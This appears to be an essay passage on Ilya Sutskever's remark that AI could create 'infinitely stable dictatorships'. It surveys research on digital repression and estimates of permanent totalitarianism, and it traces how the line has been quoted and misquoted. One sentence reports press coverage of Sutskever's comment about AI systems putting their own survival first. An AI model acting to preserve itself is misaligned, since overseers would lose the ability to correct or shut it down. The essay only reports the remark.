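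Frantz and colleagues also found that regimes with more digital repression used more torture and imprisonment, although Dragu and Lupu suggest that torture and killings may have declined partly because digital prevention makes them less necessary. The finding counts against the idea that technology already replaces loyal people, because such regimes still need torturers and jailers, who could in principle refuse.

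The best evidence about AI specifically comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how local unrest and government purchases of facial-recognition technology affect each other. As ScienceBlog reports, they used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Unrest led local governments to buy more facial recognition, and those purchases reduced later unrest. According to MIT News, the spread of the technology also boosted the country's capacity for innovation, so repression and technical progress reinforced each other. If that loop continued, it could steadily lower a regime's yearly risk of collapse, which is what permanence requires. But the study covers less than a decade in one country whose government was never close to falling, and it measures unrest rather than whether the regime survives.

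Research since then has become broader but has not tested whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Yoo and Moon complain that most work on digital repression looks at the public and neglects the elites who usually remove dictators. Sania and colleagues, writing in June 2026, compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia at ten stages, from the first idea to current use. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as merged databases and weak oversight, in democracies as well as autocracies. By 2022, a face-recognition system that Moscow had introduced as a way to pay metro fares had led to the detention of 141 people over protests. Amsterdam shut down its welfare-fraud system after audits found bias.

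This study was a qualitative comparison of systems chosen partly because enough public information about them existed. It left the forces that restrain such systems for later work, and it does not estimate how long any government will last. All of these studies cover years or, at most, a few decades. They also concern technology far short of AGI, while the argument for permanence assumes AI that can replace everyone a ruler depends on.

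### Two estimates

There is no data on permanence, so the available probabilities are informed guesses. Clare multiplies three of them to estimate the risk over roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes lasting entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The product is 0.3125%, or 1 in 320, which the guide rounds to 0.3% and gives as "about 1 in 330". Doubling all three guesses would raise the result to 2.5%, and halving them would lower it to about 0.04%. Clare says he is "pretty uncertain" about all of them, and the 5% is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

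In 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. His estimate covers different outcomes from Clare's, although the figures are close. Caplan counts only world governments, whether or not AI helps create them. Clare's broader account includes a single large country that falls under permanent totalitarian rule, and it sets no minimum number of years. Both estimates cover only totalitarian regimes, a narrower group than Sutskever's "dictatorships".

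Caplan's 5% estimate depends on the number of independent countries. He put the chance at 0.1% if that number doesn't fall over the thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, since 25% of any higher probability would exceed his total of 5%.

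## How the remark has been quoted

Early coverage of *iHuman* gave little attention to the sentence about dictatorships. Three writers instead chose Sutskever's lines about machines displacing people. Business Doc Europe's article from the 2019 premiere quoted him on AI systems that put their own survival first. In 2020, the Halifax festival review cited his claim that AGI will make humans obsolete, and the Guardian's reviewer opened with his comparison between humans and animals.

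In 2020, the reviewer for One Room With A View paraphrased the remark without naming Sutskever. The review lists "watertight dictatorships" among the film's general warnings and adds that if the machines don't get us, "those controlling them will". That is a fair reading, but "watertight" suggests a regime that nobody can escape or undermine, and leaves out how long it might last. The reviewer also complains that the film lacks an upside (mostly meaning that it offers no remedy), but does not mention Sutskever's promise that AI will end disease and poverty.

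### A new audience in November 2023

The Guardian's short film about Sutskever includes the sentence near the start. On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the film's release, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Sam Altman. The company announced Altman's return the following Wednesday. In the days between, many people wanted to know who Sutskever was and what he believed.

One viewer posted a transcript online during those days, recommending the short as a guide to Sutskever's thinking about AGI and to how the public might see him. The short had 221,000 views at the time. A later copy of the YouTube page for the Guardian's *Ilya* (2023) shows 650,823, so about two thirds of those views came after the transcript. The crisis probably caused some of this growth. One YouTube commenter came to learn more about Sutskever "after Open AI fired Sam Altman", and another thought he might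 have taken a pivotal step towards alignment that week.

The second commenter read too much into the film. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, concluded from later reporting that the board acted mainly because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of immediate worries about AI safety. Interviews from 2016 to 2019 couldn't have explained a board decision in 2023, except as background on one member's general views.

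The dictatorship line drew little comment from these viewers. In a sample of 20 comments, only one singles it out, praising it as a "fresh and deep analysis of how ai can be used", although Sutskever offers no analysis. Three discuss his comparison with animals, which he explained at more length.

The short joins pieces of interviews from a period of up to three years, with news clips in between, but another viewer liked the "monologue format" for giving Sutskever's "full flow of thought, uninterrupted by others". Someone who mistakes it for a single speech could easily think that the lines around the dictatorship sentence explain it.

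The posted transcript has no speaker names, which makes this harder to see. The newsreader's report on the call for a pause follows the dictatorship sentence in the same paragraph, as though Sutskever were still talking. Further down, the news item calling GPT-4 an early form of AGI runs into his definition of AGI without a break. A careless reader could conclude that he supported the pause and believed GPT-4 was nearly AGI, but he says neither in the film.

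An automatically generated summary beneath the transcript contains different errors. It lists the new problems as automation, cyberattacks and AI weapons, which adds automation, a problem Sutskever did not name in that passage, and omits fake news and dictatorships. It also attributes to him the belief that AGI will very probably arrive soon, though he said only that the chance was high enough to take seriously. The same kind of error could change his claim that AI has the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships into a claim that it will.

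### The promise without the warning

Lovely's article, published in January 2024, was the cover story of the winter issue of *Jacobin*, an American socialist magazine, which was about AI. It describes three camps in the argument over AI: people who fear that it could wipe out humanity, people more concerned with the harm it already does, and "boosters" who want it to advance faster. Sutskever first appears among the boosters. Lovely writes that some techno-optimists imagine a utopia that makes Karl Marx "seem unimaginative", then quotes Sutskever's promise that AI will solve employment, disease and poverty.

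The quotation is accurate, including the word "employment" where "unemployment" might be expected. It ends with "But it will also create new problems", just before Sutskever says what the problems are, and the article does not include the sentence about dictatorships.

Keeping the "but" makes some difference. Lovely goes on to say that Marc Andreessen, a billionaire investor who has written that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, agrees with Sutskever "right up until the 'but.'" An attentive reader therefore learns that Sutskever has reservations that Andreessen lacks, but not how serious they are. "New problems" could mean nothing worse than a few years of disruption in the job market, while Sutskever's list ends with dictatorships that never fall.

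The omitted sentence would also have suited Lovely's larger argument, which closes with "it's capitalism versus humanity". Lovely warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power even further, and quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calling AI that requires huge investment "anti-democratic". Lovely also quotes Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, on the appeal of building a machine that might make its owner "king-emperor of earth". Sutskever was a more senior figure than Leahy at a far more important company, and had raised a similar possibility in the film Lovely was quoting. Lovely may have left the sentence out because the passage was meant to introduce the optimists, and a warning about dictatorship would not have fit.

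Lovely cites Sutskever again later in the article, in the section on how AI might cause human extinction. After describing a population of billions of digital workers, Lovely cites Sutskever's view that solar panels and data centres will probably cover "the entire surface of the earth". This quotation makes Sutskever look much less like a booster, but it still isn't about who would control the machines.

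Lovely's excerpts in the newsletter Obsolete omit both the hopeful and the frightening halves of Sutskever's passage. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* keeps the passage about Andreessen but drops the comparison with Sutskever. All that remains from Sutskever is the remark about solar panels, to which Lovely adds, "(Where would we live? Unclear.)"

Lovely's article dates the interviews more carefully than most viewers could, saying that they took place "from 2016 through 2019". News in Levels, a news summary for language learners, gives the same range. The article is the better source for it, though both may have taken it from the Guardian.

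### The warning without the promise

Grey and Segerie (2025) gave the dictatorship sentence a much more prominent place in their chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, printing it by itself at the head of the section on power concentration. The chapter is part of the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook made up of literature reviews, so some students will probably first read Sutskever's warning there.

Grey and Segerie quote the words exactly, but the date and source they give are less reliable. They date the remark to 2017 and cite "The Guardian, 2024", although the Guardian published its short on 2 November 2023. Sutskever could have made the remark in 2017, which falls within the period of the interviews, but no public source shows the year. The date may be a slip, perhaps copied from the chapter's next section, which opens with a quotation from the historian Yuval Noah Harari also dated 2017.

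The year of the remark matters because Sutskever's email to Musk about avoiding "an AGI dictatorship" dates from September 2017. If he spoke to Schei that same year, one could plausibly argue that he had the struggle over OpenAI in mind. If he spoke in 2016, he had not yet written the email, and by 2019 the negotiations were over. The textbook's date is not reliable enough to support that argument.

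The chapter introduces Sutskever as "One of the most cited scientists ever" and as a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. These credentials are good reasons to listen to him about what AI systems may be able to do, but weaker reasons to trust him on why dictatorships survive, which depends on armies, parties and frightened officials as well as on software.

Grey and Segerie don't discuss the quotation after printing it. They begin the section by arguing that people may soon need AI systems to take part in ordinary life and that five firms control the most important models. This is quite different from a dictatorship, because five firms can compete with one another and governments can regulate them. The quotation is still somewhat relevant, because in a 2017 email Sutskever used "dictator" for a person who might control AGI through a company. But a student would have to know about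 the email to see the connection.

The end of the section is closer to what Sutskever said. Grey and Segerie point out that abolishing slavery and winning votes for women meant changing who held power, through social movements, democratic politics and sometimes revolution. They suggest that many of these changes might never have happened if earlier rulers had had perfect surveillance and automated enforcement. This is at least a partial reason to think AI could make a regime permanent.

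Long before it quotes Sutskever, the chapter classes AI-assisted authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, from which humanity could eventually recover, and a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" as an existential risk, from which it could not. This distinction would have explained the quotation better, because being "infinitely stable" is what would move a dictatorship from the first class to the second, but Grey and Segerie don't apply it to his remark.

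Quoting the warning alone also leaves out how much surer Sutskever was of the benefits. He had just called AI "a great thing" and was helping to run a company that was trying to build it, but a student who sees only the warning might think he opposed the technology.

### Longer works on AI and power

Sutskever's sentence is of little use as evidence that AI could entrench a ruler, because it contains no argument. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could seize power, makes a similar point in its own words. It suggests that after a coup the new rulers could replace even their loyal supporters with AI, which would give them "an unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power". This gives critics a mechanism to dispute, and "unprecedentedly" is more useful than "infinitely" because it invites comparison with regimes that have existed.

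80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a reposted version of Clare's guide, opens with the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. The example shows that a dictatorship doesn't have to last long to be a disaster, which Sutskever's phrase can obscure. The post also says that not much has been written about stable totalitarianism, which may be part of the appeal of a short, memorable line from a famous scientist.

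Sutskever's promise and warning are only seconds apart in the film, but someone who sees just one of them quoted won't learn about the other unless the person quoting mentions it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, divides the hopes and the difficulties between two essays, but he links them. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens by referring readers to the earlier *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what a civilisation that handled AI well might achieve.

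### Quoting it correctly

These examples are too few to show how people usually quote the line, but they include several avoidable mistakes. Other mistakes, not found in these examples, are also easy to make. For instance, readers might date the remark to 2023 because the only date beside the Guardian's YouTube video is its release date that year. The description says that the interviews come from *iHuman* but not when the documentary came out or when Sutskever spoke.

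| Mistake | Example, or risk only | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dating the words to 2017 | Grey and Segerie | Some time from 2016 to 2019 |
| Dating the Guardian short to 2024 | Grey and Segerie | 2 November 2023 |
| Dating the words to 2023 | Risk only | The sentence was already in *iHuman* in 2019 |
| Writing that AI "will" create such dictatorships | Risk only | "has the potential to create" |
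| Giving Sutskever the newsreader's words | Risk only | He does not mention the call for a pause |
| Treating the line as a worked-out position | A YouTube comment | He gives no argument for it in the film |
| Quoting the promise without the dangers | Lovely, who does keep the "but" | Add that he went on to list dangers, including dictatorships |
| Quoting the warning without the promise | Grey and Segerie | Add that he expected AI to solve disease and poverty |

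Quoting only half of the passage is misleading when the quotation is meant to show what Sutskever thinks of AI as a whole, as it is when Lovely uses him to introduce the optimists. A narrower article, such as one about AI and medicine, can reasonably leave out the warning about dictatorships.

A citation that avoids all of these mistakes can still be short:

In an interview filmed between 2016 and 2019 for Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary *iHuman* (2019), Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI predicted that AI would solve employment, disease and poverty but would also create new problems. He ended his list of those problems by saying, without elaborating, "I think AI has the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships."

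Someone quoting from the short should add that the Guardian re-edited the interviews and published them on 2 November 2023.
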